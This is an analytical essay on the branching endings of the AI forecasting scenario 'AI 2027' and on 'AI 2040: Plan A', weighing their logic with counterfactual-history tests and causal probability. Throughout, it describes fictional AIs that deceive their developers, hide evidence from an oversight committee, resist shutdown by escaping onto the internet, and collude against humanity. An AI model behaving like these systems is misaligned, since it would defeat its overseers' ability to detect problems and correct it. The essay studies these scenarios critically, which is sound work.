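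The committee vote does less well on clarity, which Levy also asks for. He points out that the consequences of Franz Ferdinand surviving in June 1914 depend on how he survives. Austria-Hungary might have responded one way if the assassin had missed him and killed only his wife, and another way if nobody had tried to kill him at all. Similarly, the consequences of the vote depend on why two members change sides. They will probably support a long and expensive investigation if they have come to believe that Agent-4 is deceiving them, but if they are trying to calm the public, they may want to return to full speed as soon as the headlines stop. The slowdown ending needs a motive closer to the first, but a 6–4 vote is consistent with both.

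To test compatibility, a writer has to list everything else the changed world requires. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that cars would have developed in their place. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that the technology behind cars would also have made railways possible, so the two assumptions contradicted each other.

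I find no contradiction of that kind in the slowdown ending, but a lot has to go right. Outside experts have to expose Agent-4 quickly, rival companies have to give up their computing power, and a few months have to be enough to make a safe replacement. The shared trajectory allows all of these, but the vote doesn't guarantee any of them.

The test of known regularities is the hardest for any story about superhuman AI to pass. Levy admits that even the study of international relations has few firm laws, and he accepts weaker generalisations that hold under particular conditions. Careful historians can still learn a lot from those. Frank Harvey, a political scientist, examined whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq as president. He considered Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, American intelligence failures and public opinion, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too.

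Nobody has a comparable record for an AI that can outthink its developers. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that forecasting its strategy is like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They can draw on real research for some steps, such as using probes to detect deception, and other people can test those steps on existing models. But the evidence quickly becomes scarcer after the vote. Levy recommends short causal chains because each extra link is another chance for something unexpected to intervene. By that standard, a claim about what OpenBrain does in the week after the vote deserves far more confidence than a claim about 2030.

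### Whether the committee could change its mind

Changing an event may also make less difference than it seems to, because something later leads to the same outcome. In 1965 the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku just before the United States escalated the war in Vietnam, and many people have treated the attack as an important cause. McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if one attack didn't happen, another soon would.

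Capoccia and Kelemen reject one famous turning point on similar grounds. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that European law gives rights directly to individuals and overrides conflicting national laws. These rulings were necessary for the legal system that followed. But the court had a lasting interest in extending its power and a steady supply of cases in which to do it. If it hadn't made the rulings then, it might well have made them later.

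The Oversight Committee could also revisit its decision. It could vote to continue in October and meet again in November, when the safety team has more evidence, or vote to slow down and reverse itself when DeepCent catches up.

Kokotajlo and colleagues address the first of these possibilities directly. In the race ending, Agent-4's successor knows what evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure none appears. If that is right, the October vote is a critical juncture, because the chance to choose disappears soon afterwards. But this ending requires the AIs to go from getting caught in September to hiding everything that matters by November. That is possible, since the successor is much more capable, but it is a claim about technology, and a reader who doubts it should think the vote matters less.

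Capoccia and Kelemen distinguish a juncture from a tipping point, at which a cause that has been building for years crosses a threshold. If the danger in *AI 2027* comes from handing a little more of the company over to AI every month, October 2027 may be closer to a tipping point. In that case, a vote in June might have done more good for less sacrifice, and by October many of the important choices would already have been made.

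### Decisions, unknown facts and changed assumptions

The committee's vote is a fork made by a decision. Many forks in writing about the future are questions of fact instead. In *Possible Futures* (2026), an essay published in November, Fernando Borretti draws a tree that runs from the present to ten possible worlds, with forks such as:

- whether we reach artificial superintelligence, or progress fizzles out and leaves AIs that are still worse than people at some things;
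- whether we solve alignment;
- whether an AI with its own values would destroy us or mostly leave us alone;
- whether there is one superintelligence, a few or many.

If we reach superintelligence and fail to align it, luck with its values, rather than anyone's decision, determines whether we get "Classic Doom" or a benign superintelligence, which may go off to another star and leave us in peace. The branch closest to a decision is the one Borretti calls the "Butlerian Jihad", after a crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. In that branch, something like an international agreement stops the development of superintelligence.

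If a fork in a scenario is a decision, we can ask who should decide and what they should choose. If it is an unknown fact, it is more useful to find out more or prepare for both answers. Some forks are a mixture. Whether we solve alignment depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody can choose, and on how much effort people choose to make.

The committee in *AI 2027* votes on whether to continue or slow down without knowing whether Agent-4 is misaligned, so there are four possible situations. *AI 2027* shows only the two in which Agent-4 is misaligned. It has no ending in which Agent-4 is trustworthy and the committee gives up America's lead over a false alarm, although the members who vote to continue fear this outcome. Before the committee meets, the narrator tells readers that Agent-4 is misaligned, which makes the vote look like a test of courage or good sense when the committee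 is betting on a fact it doesn't know.

A writer can also make a fork by changing an assumption. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) returns to the world of *AI 2027* with two main differences. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind, and Agent-4, which does not resist in the original slowdown ending, fights back. The story keeps the original dates because changing too many things at once would make the analysis less clear.

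In this version, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The memo leaks in October as before, but there is no committee vote. The President orders that Agent-4 and a competitor's AI test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, but the government judges that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. By then Agent-4 has allied with China's leading AI. In November it spreads copies of itself across the internet and offers its services to governments in several dozen countries.

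The Americans make roughly the choice that saves humanity in the slowdown ending, but this time it fails to contain Agent-4. This is the best evidence in any of these stories that the vote's importance depends on things outside the committee's control. The comparison can't show which things, because the two stories differ in both main assumptions, how close the competitors are and whether Agent-4 resists, and no version changes only one. AI Futures Project also changed several smaller assumptions, making alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important.

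### A fork that the writers made

When Turner argues that Germany could have taken another path in January 1933, he relies on documents he did not write. A historian can infer that a decision was close if the minutes of a real meeting record a 6–4 vote, but the 6–4 votes in *AI 2027* don't support that inference because Kokotajlo and colleagues invented them. Nothing in the shared trajectory would have stopped the team from choosing 9–1 instead, in which case five members would have had to change sides to reverse the result. The matching margins even suggest that the two results are about equally likely, although the team found the race ending more plausible.

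Levy warns that a contingent event need not have contingent effects. The election of 2000 was about as close as an election can be, but if Harvey is right, either result would have led to war in Iraq. A novelist could easily write one story in which Gore wins and stays out of Iraq and another in which Bush wins and invades. Both would be believable, and a reader who compared them would conclude that the ballots in Florida decided whether there was a war, with no hint of Harvey's evidence to the contrary.

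A written fork therefore assumes that the future depends on the chosen event. The scenario's future depends on the vote, but the real one might not. The historians' tests help to expose weak forks, but a fork can pass them all and still be wrong, because the writer supplies both the event and its effects.

The best argument for writing both endings is that it forces the authors to work out what the outcome would have to depend on. It is much harder to write month by month how humanity survives, starting from the same stolen model, the same rival and the same deceptive AI, than to say that it would survive if people were more careful. Eli Lifland told Filan that the team wanted to show the main differences and decision points between the two outcomes. For a while they tried to write a slowdown ending that would still turn out well if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment. They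 couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because a longer pause needed geopolitical assumptions they didn't believe. Lifland agreed that humanity gets luckier than it should in several places in the ending they published.

Lifland and his colleagues started from human survival and found that changing two votes was far from enough to produce it. The historian Paul Schroeder used a similar method on the First World War. Most people who write counterfactual history make a small change and ask what follows, but Schroeder started from peace and asked what it would have required. He concluded that the necessary changes were too many and too difficult, and that the war was therefore not a matter of chance.

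I think this reply is largely right, and it gives a better reason to write two endings than the vote does. The team learned that their good outcome also depends on how quickly researchers can solve alignment and how long a rival will wait. Other people can investigate both claims. But the lesson is still about the team's own picture of the world, and failing to write a story is weak evidence that it couldn't happen. The same team later wrote a much longer delay into *AI 2040*, from a different starting point.

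## Writing the race ending and the slowdown ending

After the vote, the two endings of *AI 2027* each cover less than three years. The events leading up to 2030 are much more alike than the outcomes.

### From the vote to 2030

Kokotajlo and colleagues date the main events like this:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain makes quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. | OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, catches it lying and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, is weaker but reasons in readable English. |
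| November and December 2027 | Agent-5 wins the committee's trust and begins advising senior officials. The President turns down a pause treaty with China. | The President closes the AI projects of five American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power. Talks with China come to nothing. |
| First half of 2028 | Agent-5 far surpasses humans in every field, and OpenBrain releases it to the public. | OpenBrain builds an AI with the goals it intended, then a superintelligence, Safer-4. |
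| US–China deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2030 | The AI that enforces the deal wipes out humanity. | China's government falls in a bloodless coup, and a world government forms under American control. |

By 2028 the two stories share most of their plot. In both, China wants a slowdown before the end of 2027 and doesn't get one. China and the United States then set up special economic zones where AIs direct human workers as they build factories, and production climbs towards a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the effect on jobs in nearly the same words in both endings, saying that AIs in government manage the change "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". An American reading the news in late 2029 couldn't easily tell which ending she was living in, because in both she would have a basic income, cures for many diseases and a recent treaty with China.

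The treaty works the same way. The leading American and Chinese AIs negotiate it and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both countries gradually install in place of their old AIs. Doing this gradually should make trust unnecessary, because a country that cheats when the swap is 30% complete has to fight the new AIs on 30% of its own infrastructure, as well as everything its rival has.

In the race ending, neither of the AIs negotiating the treaty has the goals its developers intended, and they strike a bargain at humanity's expense. In the slowdown ending, only the Chinese AI is misaligned. Safer-4 reports the real terms to the White House and secures most of the resources in space, while the Chinese AI betrays its own government for a share of the rest. In the story, humanity's survival depends on whether America's AI is aligned by the time the two AIs bargain, and the vote matters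 because it affects whether that happens.

The slowdown that follows the vote sets OpenBrain back only about three months. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, while Safer-1 manages only 20-fold. But by January 2028 the next version performs about as well as Agent-4 did in October. Another version reaches 200-fold in February, and superintelligence arrives in April.

### Two endings, two methods

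The team wrote the race ending forwards, one step at a time. For the slowdown ending, they started from the same branch point and asked what would be most likely to leave humans in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the scenario's footnotes that this was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation".

The race ending is a guess at the likeliest path from October 2027, and the slowdown ending is a guess at the likeliest path among those that end well. The team didn't publish the likeliest path after a vote to slow down, in which humanity might lose even though the committee made the better choice. The two published endings therefore differ in how they were written as well as in how the committee votes.

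Suppose the committee slows down in 50 of 100 possible futures and continues in the other 50. Humans stay in control in 10 of the futures where it slows down and in 1 of those where it continues. A writer who looks only at the 11 good futures finds a vote to slow down in 10 of them, or 91%, and sensibly puts one in the story. The vote raises the chance of a good outcome from 2% to 20%, but most futures with that vote still end badly.

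Lifland gave several reasons on AXRP, Filan's podcast, for writing two endings. The team wanted to show the main decision points and work out what success would look like, and it found the exercise useful for its own thinking. It also worried that a single ending would make it seem more confident than it was, and it hoped to appeal to a wider audience. These concerns are sensible, but including a second ending partly to signal doubt doesn't show readers how much doubt there is.

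Kokotajlo and colleagues also wanted to provoke people more optimistic than themselves. They think Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something like the slowdown ending, or arguably for the race ending with an AI that turns out to be trustworthy. They ask the companies to write ten pages showing their own view of success.

### Why the better ending failed

The team's attempts at a good ending with a longer pause failed partly because they started in October 2027, when superintelligence is about six months away even with the slowdown. A long pause needs a way to check that the other country is pausing too, and Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, estimates that suitable monitoring technology for data centres would take a year or two to get ready. Governments could instead switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it, which Kokotajlo and colleagues consider the most reliable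 option but an extremely costly one.

The team's expectations about politicians matter at least as much. In the race ending, China offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause, most of the American public wants to negotiate, and the President refuses. In the slowdown ending, neither government wants to be seen giving in. When the team later wrote *AI 2040*, it let itself assume that America would choose well, which allowed it to write a ten-year delay. It also allowed more time for events in the scenario, with a deal in 2029 and superintelligence due in 2030.

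The failed drafts are therefore mainly evidence that their writers didn't expect the US government to want a long pause, and that October 2027 would be very late to start arranging one.

### How much luck the slowdown ending needs

Even the published version needs a lot to go right after the vote:

- Agent-4 doesn't fight back. It mostly keeps to its assigned tasks while researchers gather enough evidence to shut it down.
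- The heads of rival companies give up their projects without suing and accept token payments for their computing power.
- Researchers get from a deceptive AI to an aligned one in about three months.
- Nobody in the leadership seizes power, although a few people fantasise about it and some hold back only because they fear betrayal.
- China considers going to war to stop America's lead from growing, and doesn't.
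- Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, although its developers can no longer follow its work and AIs wrote most of its safety tests.
- The committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair.

A sceptic could call this a seven-miracles scenario, after the "three-miracles" story that Wack's team wrote for Shell. If each event has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all seven is about 8%. At 90% each, it is about 48%. The objection therefore depends on how unlikely each event is, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede part of it. They describe the ending as muddling through, partly thanks to luck, "rude awakenings" and virtuous people winning power struggles, and they call its technical assumptions optimistic.

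Still, the list overstates how much the authors favour the slowdown ending. The race ending also has an arms build-up that doesn't lead to war, so peace isn't an advantage given only to the slowdown ending. A power grab or a rigged election would change who rules, but humans could survive either. The remaining events are connected, because if alignment is easier than many researchers fear, both the aligned AI in January and the aligned superintelligence in April become much more likely.

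The slowdown ending still depends on one very large assumption about alignment and two smaller ones about Agent-4 and the rival companies. AI 2027 does describe how alignment could be solved. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but humans can read its reasoning, so researchers can try one training method after another and see what goals each produces. AIs do most of the work, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think would take hundreds of top human researchers many years without AI help.

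People could at least test this method on today's models. The weak point is a later step, in which each AI has to vouch for a successor that humans can't understand. That step will seem close to miraculous to readers who think alignment is hard, but not to those who think it is fairly easy. Agent-4's restraint is also open to doubt, because in the same team's 2026 story it fights back and escapes.

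If most paths from October 2027 end in disaster, any path that ends well will include some luck, however carefully someone writes it. Lifland told AXRP that all the authors would agree that the people in the slowdown ending can't be very confident things will go well. The luck misleads readers only if they attribute everything that happens after the vote to the vote itself.

### Forks without a signpost

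*AI 2027* marks one fork, but both endings contain later decisions that could have been forks. The clearest comes in November 2027 of the race ending, when the President refuses a pause treaty. DeepCent is three months behind by then, and China's leader is frightened by evidence that the AIs are misaligned. The President nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask him, "Why stop when we are winning?"

Agent-5 already has great influence at this point, but humans could probably still switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December was probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. So when the treaty comes up, a different answer might still have helped. The scenario covers the treaty in two short paragraphs, but gives the committee's vote a memo, a leak, congressional subpoenas and a debate between researchers.

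The slowdown ending has a similar moment in February 2028. Safer-3, which gives superhuman advice, lays out three strategies for the President:

- keep America's AIs bottled up and fall behind China;
- race hard until America can crush China, at the risk of nuclear war;
- make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and more time to be careful.

Safer-3 still sees some risk of losing control of its successors and thinks extra time would reduce it. The President chooses to race anyway, a strategy the story calls "We win, they lose". In April, some of the safety team beg for more time before building on Safer-4, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

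Humanity thus races in the slowdown ending too, for much the same reason as in the race ending. The decision to press on in October 2027 leads to extinction, but a decision to press on four months later, in the slowdown branch, leads to American victory and a golden age. Although racing itself hasn't changed, the AI is now aligned. Anyone who takes a general rule about caution from the October vote has to explain why the President could ignore it in February without disaster.

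A third ending, in which he takes the deal, would have been worth writing. It would show whether a slower pace still matters once an AI appears to be aligned. The October vote can't show this because Agent-4 is misaligned in both branches.

### How hopeful the hopeful ending is

By the end of 2027, an enlarged committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the most capable AIs in America. The last unmarked fork comes after the superintelligences have remade the world, when the committee's members have to decide whether to give up that control. The main story doesn't include their decision.

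In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether the committee would keep power or give it up, and call both outcomes plausible. If some members oppose a power grab, they can alert Congress, which could demand control of the AIs and later pass it on to the public. Or the committee could purge its dissenters and keep power permanently, perhaps while still holding elections that look normal, because the AI can steer public opinion. Members who had committed crimes would have an extra reason to keep power, since superintelligent investigators might otherwise uncover those crimes.

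When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the slowdown ending "a more hopeful way things could end". They expected the long-run result to be very good for most people, compared with what those people expected in 2025. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) describes the two outcomes as annihilation and, "from the US perspective", utopia. The qualification is fair, because in the slowdown ending American and Chinese AIs plan the overthrow of China's government for years, and the world government that follows flies the United Nations flag but is obviously under American control.

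AI Futures Project now describes its earlier work more darkly. In the foreword to *AI 2040*, it writes that it had predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, calls the likely outcome "oligarchy or extinction".

This goes further than both the original text, which left open whether the committee would give up its power, and a later passage of the same foreword. In that passage, AI Futures Project expects that a tiny group would control the only superintelligences "for some months", and that some of the options the AIs offered would amount to taking over the world. People with that much power might well keep it, but they could also give it up.

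The new description also helps make the case for a third way, which is a reason to treat it with some care, but it corrects a common reading of the slowdown ending. In that ending, people had good reason to hope they would survive and live well. They had much less reason to hope for a say in how the world was run, and people outside the United States had the least. The authors now see the committee's choice in October 2027 as one between a catastrophe and a much milder outcome that they would still like to avoid.

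### AI 2040 and its alternatives

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the team's attempt to write a scenario it would recommend. According to Alexander, it begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, heading for a poorly controlled surge in AI capability. This time the American government sees the danger and proposes a joint regime to China, which agrees in 2029.

The deal begins with chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can control the supply of new ones. The team estimates that inspectors find about 98.5% of existing chips, helped by sales records and the size of large data centres. The governments then move these chips into data centres where each side can see what the other is doing. They also publish all AI research, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

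The two countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at systems about as capable as the best human experts. These systems are weak enough to control but can still do a great deal of alignment research. The world waits until 2040 to build superintelligence.

Alexander gives three reasons why the team didn't plan for a longer wait. Treaties decay, and he says the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of its chips might need somewhat more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. As chips and algorithms improve, training a dangerous AI eventually takes so little hardware that nobody can police it.

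AI Futures Project contrasts this path with four others. Timewell (2026) summarises Plan B as sabotaging China's AI effort, Plan C as using some of America's lead to work on safety, Plan D as racing at full speed, and Plan S as halting development indefinitely. The endings of *AI 2027* fit this scheme quite well. The race ending is close to Plan D. The slowdown ending starts as Plan C, with the three months that OpenBrain spends on Safer-1 and Safer-2, and then moves towards Plan B, as American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%. If this comparison is right, the team now ranks both endings below a path that neither of them follows.

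The new design also changes what AI Futures Project claims. The group recommends that governments adopt Plan A and doesn't expect them to, but it offers the later effects in the story as predictions. In the notation used earlier, it is trying to describe P(outcome | adoption), and it makes no claim in the story that P(adoption) is high. A critic can therefore contradict the prediction by arguing that the deal would collapse within five years of signing, but not by arguing that Washington would never sign.

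That separation is cleaner than anything in *AI 2027*, but adoption isn't a single event. Alexander says that America makes only good choices in this story, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests. America therefore has to keep choosing well until 2040. Suppose the elections of 2032 and 2036 each carried a 20% chance of a president who would abandon the deal. The chance of losing the deal would be 1 − 0.8², or 36%, even if everything else worked. Alexander attributes such lasting good judgement to trustworthy AI forecasters advising voters and politicians, which is itself an optimistic prediction.

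### Backcasting and scenario scrutiny

On the island with the ageing ferry, a forecaster would ask whether a ferry will still run in 2035. Someone using backcasting would start with a reliable ferry in 2035 and reason backwards. The boat must arrive by 2034 to allow for trials, so the council must order it by 2031, which means getting a loan by 2030, the year of the vote on the bridge. The exercise gives the islanders a set of deadlines rather than a probability, and they may discover that they have already missed one.

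Energy planners often use the method. AI Futures Project links to the International Energy Agency's *Net Zero by 2050* as a precedent for its own work. That report fixes the end point in its title and works out what has to happen before then.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is an unusually constrained form of backcasting. It had to start with Agent-4 already running and China two months behind, and end with humans in control, so only the route could vary. For *AI 2040*, the authors chose a better starting point and policies that they thought would lead to a good outcome, then simulated forwards to see what those policies would do.

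That second step is close to what the team calls scenario scrutiny. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The team thinks many proposals fail. A scenario writer has to settle details that a reasonable-sounding sentence like "America should slow down for safety" leaves out, such as who gives the order, what DeepCent does that month, how anyone verifies the slowdown, and who wins the next election. The abandoned drafts of the slowdown ending look like an early case. A long pause beginning in October 2027 failed the test, which showed that it needed an agreement with China.

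Scenario scrutiny is best at finding gaps like this. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a policy would work, because its supporters can keep revising the story until the policy succeeds. In the foreword to *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project says few people use the method because testing their own proposal may reveal embarrassing problems, and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain.

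Supporters of other plans could help by writing their own scenarios, and AI Futures Project invites them to do so in a list of research ideas. It says nobody has publicly worked through the alternatives in nearly as much detail. This makes the comparison between the five plans lopsided. Critics can check Plan A's 90 pages and more than a dozen supplements for mistakes, but those pages also make the plan easier to imagine than an indefinite halt, for which nobody has written a scenario.

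Much of the detail may not reach the people who argue about the plan, either. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects most people to reduce the plan to a few sentences about steps such as slowing AI down, making a deal with China and monitoring the world's computing power. Scenario scrutiny was supposed to improve on policy proposals like these.

### Whether the deal could work

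Plan A asks the leader in a race to give up its lead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman (2026) argues that this is the real obstacle and that better monitoring can't remove it. To attract China, the plan offers access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that kept America far ahead as containment.

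Alexander's case for the plan answers half of Friedman's objection. He argues that an enforced tie would suit China because it is losing the race, and that China shares the fear of moving too fast. That makes Chinese agreement fairly believable. But the team assumes American agreement without arguing for it, so the story offers nothing to persuade someone who shares Friedman's doubts. If China caught up before 2029, the problem would partly reverse, with America keener on a deal and China less so. Friedman's objection doesn't show that Plan A would be bad if both governments adopted it, but a recommendation has to be something a government could plausibly do.

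*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) raises a different objection, that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. The two countries can see each other's data centres, but someone still has to decide when AI is safe enough to go further and what happens if they disagree. The plan's authors reply that transparency would be a significant improvement on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case, and that they would welcome a better structure. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it does less to support the story, which depends on two rivals settling every such dispute peacefully for about eleven years.

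One reader, commenting under AI Futures Project's announcement, thought the team had missed the most likely political response. If voters were frightened and angry with AI companies, the American government might take the companies over, which would be easier to campaign on than a treaty. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* gives this some support, since its President uses emergency powers to close five AI projects within weeks of the vote. A plan that relies on dozens of private companies needs to include a reason why he wouldn't use those powers again.

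Séb Krier, another critic, argued that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that the exact opposite is true. This is a good point about the policy, since a decade with AIs that humans can still contain allows far more trial and error than a race does. But Krier's impression is easy to understand, because a year-by-year story that runs to 2040 looks like a schedule, however flexible the policy behind it.

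The most worrying criticism of Plan A is that if the deal fails, AI might advance far faster than if nobody had paused. The plan pauses improvements in AI software from about 2030 but lets the stock of computing power grow. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), total computing power rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or 10,000-fold altogether. If the deal broke down, software could start improving again with all that hardware available.

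There are reasons to accept the build-up. The AIs that do the alignment research need computing power, and a secret project with 100,000 chips gains much less when both governments openly own vastly more. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's data centres, a deterrent the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. But a deterrent can fail in the same crisis that ends a treaty. The main story follows the path on which the deal holds, though the team has written a supplement on how it might decline. An ending that branched off in 2033, with the treaty broken and a hundred times as much computing power in place, would subject Plan A to the kind of scrutiny the team asks of others.

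## Putting probabilities on the branches

An ending in which the treaty breaks down would show one more way Plan A could go, but readers wouldn't know how likely it was unless someone put a probability on each branch. The usual tool for this is an event tree, a diagram with a fork for each uncertain event and a probability on each line leaving the fork.

### An event tree for the October vote

Take some invented numbers. When the committee in *AI 2027* meets, it has a 30% chance of voting to slow down. A good outcome, in which humans survive and stay in control, has a 40% chance after a vote to slow down and a 10% chance after a vote to race on. The two forks produce four kinds of future:

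| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Race | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |

The total chance of a good outcome is 0.12 + 0.07 = 0.19. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes forecasting as listing the possible worlds, estimating how likely each one is and what would happen in it, and combining the results.

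A slowdown vote raises the chance of a good outcome from 0.1 to 0.4, a difference of 0.3, however likely that vote is. If campaigners raised the chance of a slowdown vote from 0.3 to 0.6, the overall chance of a good outcome would rise from 0.19 to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28. This gain of nine percentage points is the extra 0.3 chance of a slowdown vote multiplied by the 0.3 difference. Even with the chance of a slowdown vote doubled, there would still be a 72% chance of disaster.

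*AI 2027* has endings for only two of the four cells, the slowdown that succeeds and the race that fails. With these numbers, a slowdown is more likely to fail than to succeed. To a reader who sees only the two published endings, the vote appears to raise the probability of success from 0 to 1, although these numbers give an increase of only 0.3.

All of these figures apply only if the world reaches the October vote in the first place.

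### When the difference measures contingency

The probabilities must be causal for us to conclude that changing the vote would add 30 points to the chance of a good outcome. Causal probabilities describe what would happen if someone changed the vote and left everything before it alone. An ordinary conditional probability describes the futures in which the committee votes to slow down, and those futures may be safer for other reasons.

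In 38 of 100 imagined futures that reach the vote, researchers have good tools for reading an AI's thoughts.

| | Committee slows down | Committee races on |
|---|---|---|
| Good tools (38 futures) | 24, of which 12 end well | 14, of which 7 end well |
| Poor tools (62 futures) | 6, of which none end well | 56, of which none end well |

The totals match the event tree. The committee slows down in 30 futures, of which 12 end well, and races on in 70, of which 7 end well. But the vote has no effect on the outcome. With good tools, half the futures end well whichever way the committee votes, and with poor tools none do, so 19 would still end well if someone forced the committee to slow down in all 100. Slowdowns and good outcomes occur together because good tools give the committee convincing evidence and also help researchers make the AI safe.

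The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. P(good | slowdown) is the chance of a good outcome among futures with a slowdown, which is 0.4 in both examples. P(good | do(slowdown)) is the chance of a good outcome if somebody imposes a slowdown from outside, which is 0.19 in the second example. Contingency is the difference between P(good | do(slowdown)) and P(good | do(race)), and in the second example the difference is zero.

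The error can also go the other way. If governments slow AI down only when the danger is already extreme, slowdowns will look less useful than they are. In the same way, the strongest drugs can seem to do harm because doctors give them to the sickest patients.

A branching scenario has the advantage of holding the past fixed. Both endings of *AI 2027* start with the same Agent-4, the same tools and the same Chinese rival, so within the story only the vote (and whatever changed two members' minds) can explain why they end differently. But a forecaster asked for the chance of a good outcome given a slowdown will naturally imagine the kind of world in which a committee would slow down. That world may have a different past, so the slowdown may not be the only thing affecting the forecaster's estimate.

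In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 20% chance of doom from AI and a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause in time. His estimate of doom is a few points above 20% if there is no pause and a few points below 20% once he allows for the possibility of one, and he rounds both to 20%. If the 20% applied to worlds without a pause, and a pause removed the danger completely, his overall figure would be 0.6 × 20% = 12%. His figure is higher partly because he expects a pause mostly to delay the danger. He also thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that are already safer, because slower progress and more warning signs help with both pausing and alignment.

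If those figures are 22% and 18%, the chance of doom given a pause would be (18 − 0.6 × 22) / 0.4 = 12%, ten points lower than without one. By Alexander's argument, part of that gap exists only because pauses happen in safer worlds. He also thinks that a very good alignment team with years to work and plenty of computing power would have a chance of doom 20 points lower than a mediocre, rushed one. On these numbers, the risk would differ more between the branches of a scenario that split over the quality of the safety work than between those of one that split over a pause, although a pause is one way to give the team those years.

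Alexander makes the same distinction when he considers negotiations. He thinks there would be a 15% chance of a well-designed deal if the United States decided today that it wanted a pause and approached China. He imagines the Trump administration's attitude "magically changing", which is Pearl's "do", and deliberately leaves out the alarming events that would probably have to come first. Those events might frighten China too, so a deal could be more likely in worlds where Washington actually changes its mind.

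### One story or a class of futures

A figure like 30% has to refer to the whole class of futures that a written ending represents, because by the conjunction rule the exact story has almost no chance of coming true. Someone has to define which futures belong to that class before giving it a probability. Lifland told Filan that the team aimed for the most likely answer on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and the government's involvement, so readers who want odds would do better to ask about those.

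A branch's probability can depend heavily on which outcomes it covers. Alexander's 20% is the chance that AIs will want to eliminate humanity by the time humans can no longer stop them. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that the future is permanently ruined in some other way, for instance by a regime with abhorrent values. That adds 0.8 × 30% = 24%, for a total of 44%. The race ending could therefore have a probability of 20% if it stands for extinction, or 44% if it stands for every permanent catastrophe.

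The slowdown ending is even harder to classify. A committee that keeps power forever counts as a good outcome if the test is human survival and human control, but many people would call it a catastrophe. Two forecasters could agree about every event in the story and still give very different odds of a good outcome.

### The odds the authors have given

*AI 2027* gives no odds for either of its endings. Lifland confirmed to Filan that the team thought the race ending more likely, and said that its members differed on the exact probability of the slowdown going well. Max Harms of MIRI went further, calling the race ending "the only realistic path presented". Because "more likely" could mean 55% or 95%, readers can't tell from these remarks how far Harms and the team disagree.

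The authors have given related odds elsewhere. Kokotajlo gave the *New York Times* a general forecast about AI ten months before *AI 2027* came out, and Alexander's post was online by June 2026. The Plan A figures come from *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo recorded at the end of July 2026.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Probability |
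|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Kokotajlo | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | 70% |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* team | Race ending or slowdown ending | None given |
| By June 2026 | Alexander | AIs that humans can't stop want to eliminate humanity | 20% |
| By June 2026 | Alexander | A well-designed US–China pause happens in time | 40% |
| July 2026 | *AI 2040* team | Plan A or something like it happens | 5–20% |
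| July 2026 | Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe, given Plan A | About 15% |

The figures for Plan A are much more informative than the wording of its launch. AI Futures Project announced the plan as "plausible enough to aim for", which a reader could easily take to mean an even chance. Neither the announcement nor Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* gives a probability. Multiplying the two figures from July puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A and avoid total catastrophe between 0.05 × 0.85 and 0.2 × 0.85, or roughly 4% to 17%.

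Alexander's 40% for a pause is consistent with the team's 5–20% for Plan A, because Plan A also requires governments to make AI research public and help other countries catch up. Kokotajlo thinks making the research public is probably the least likely part.

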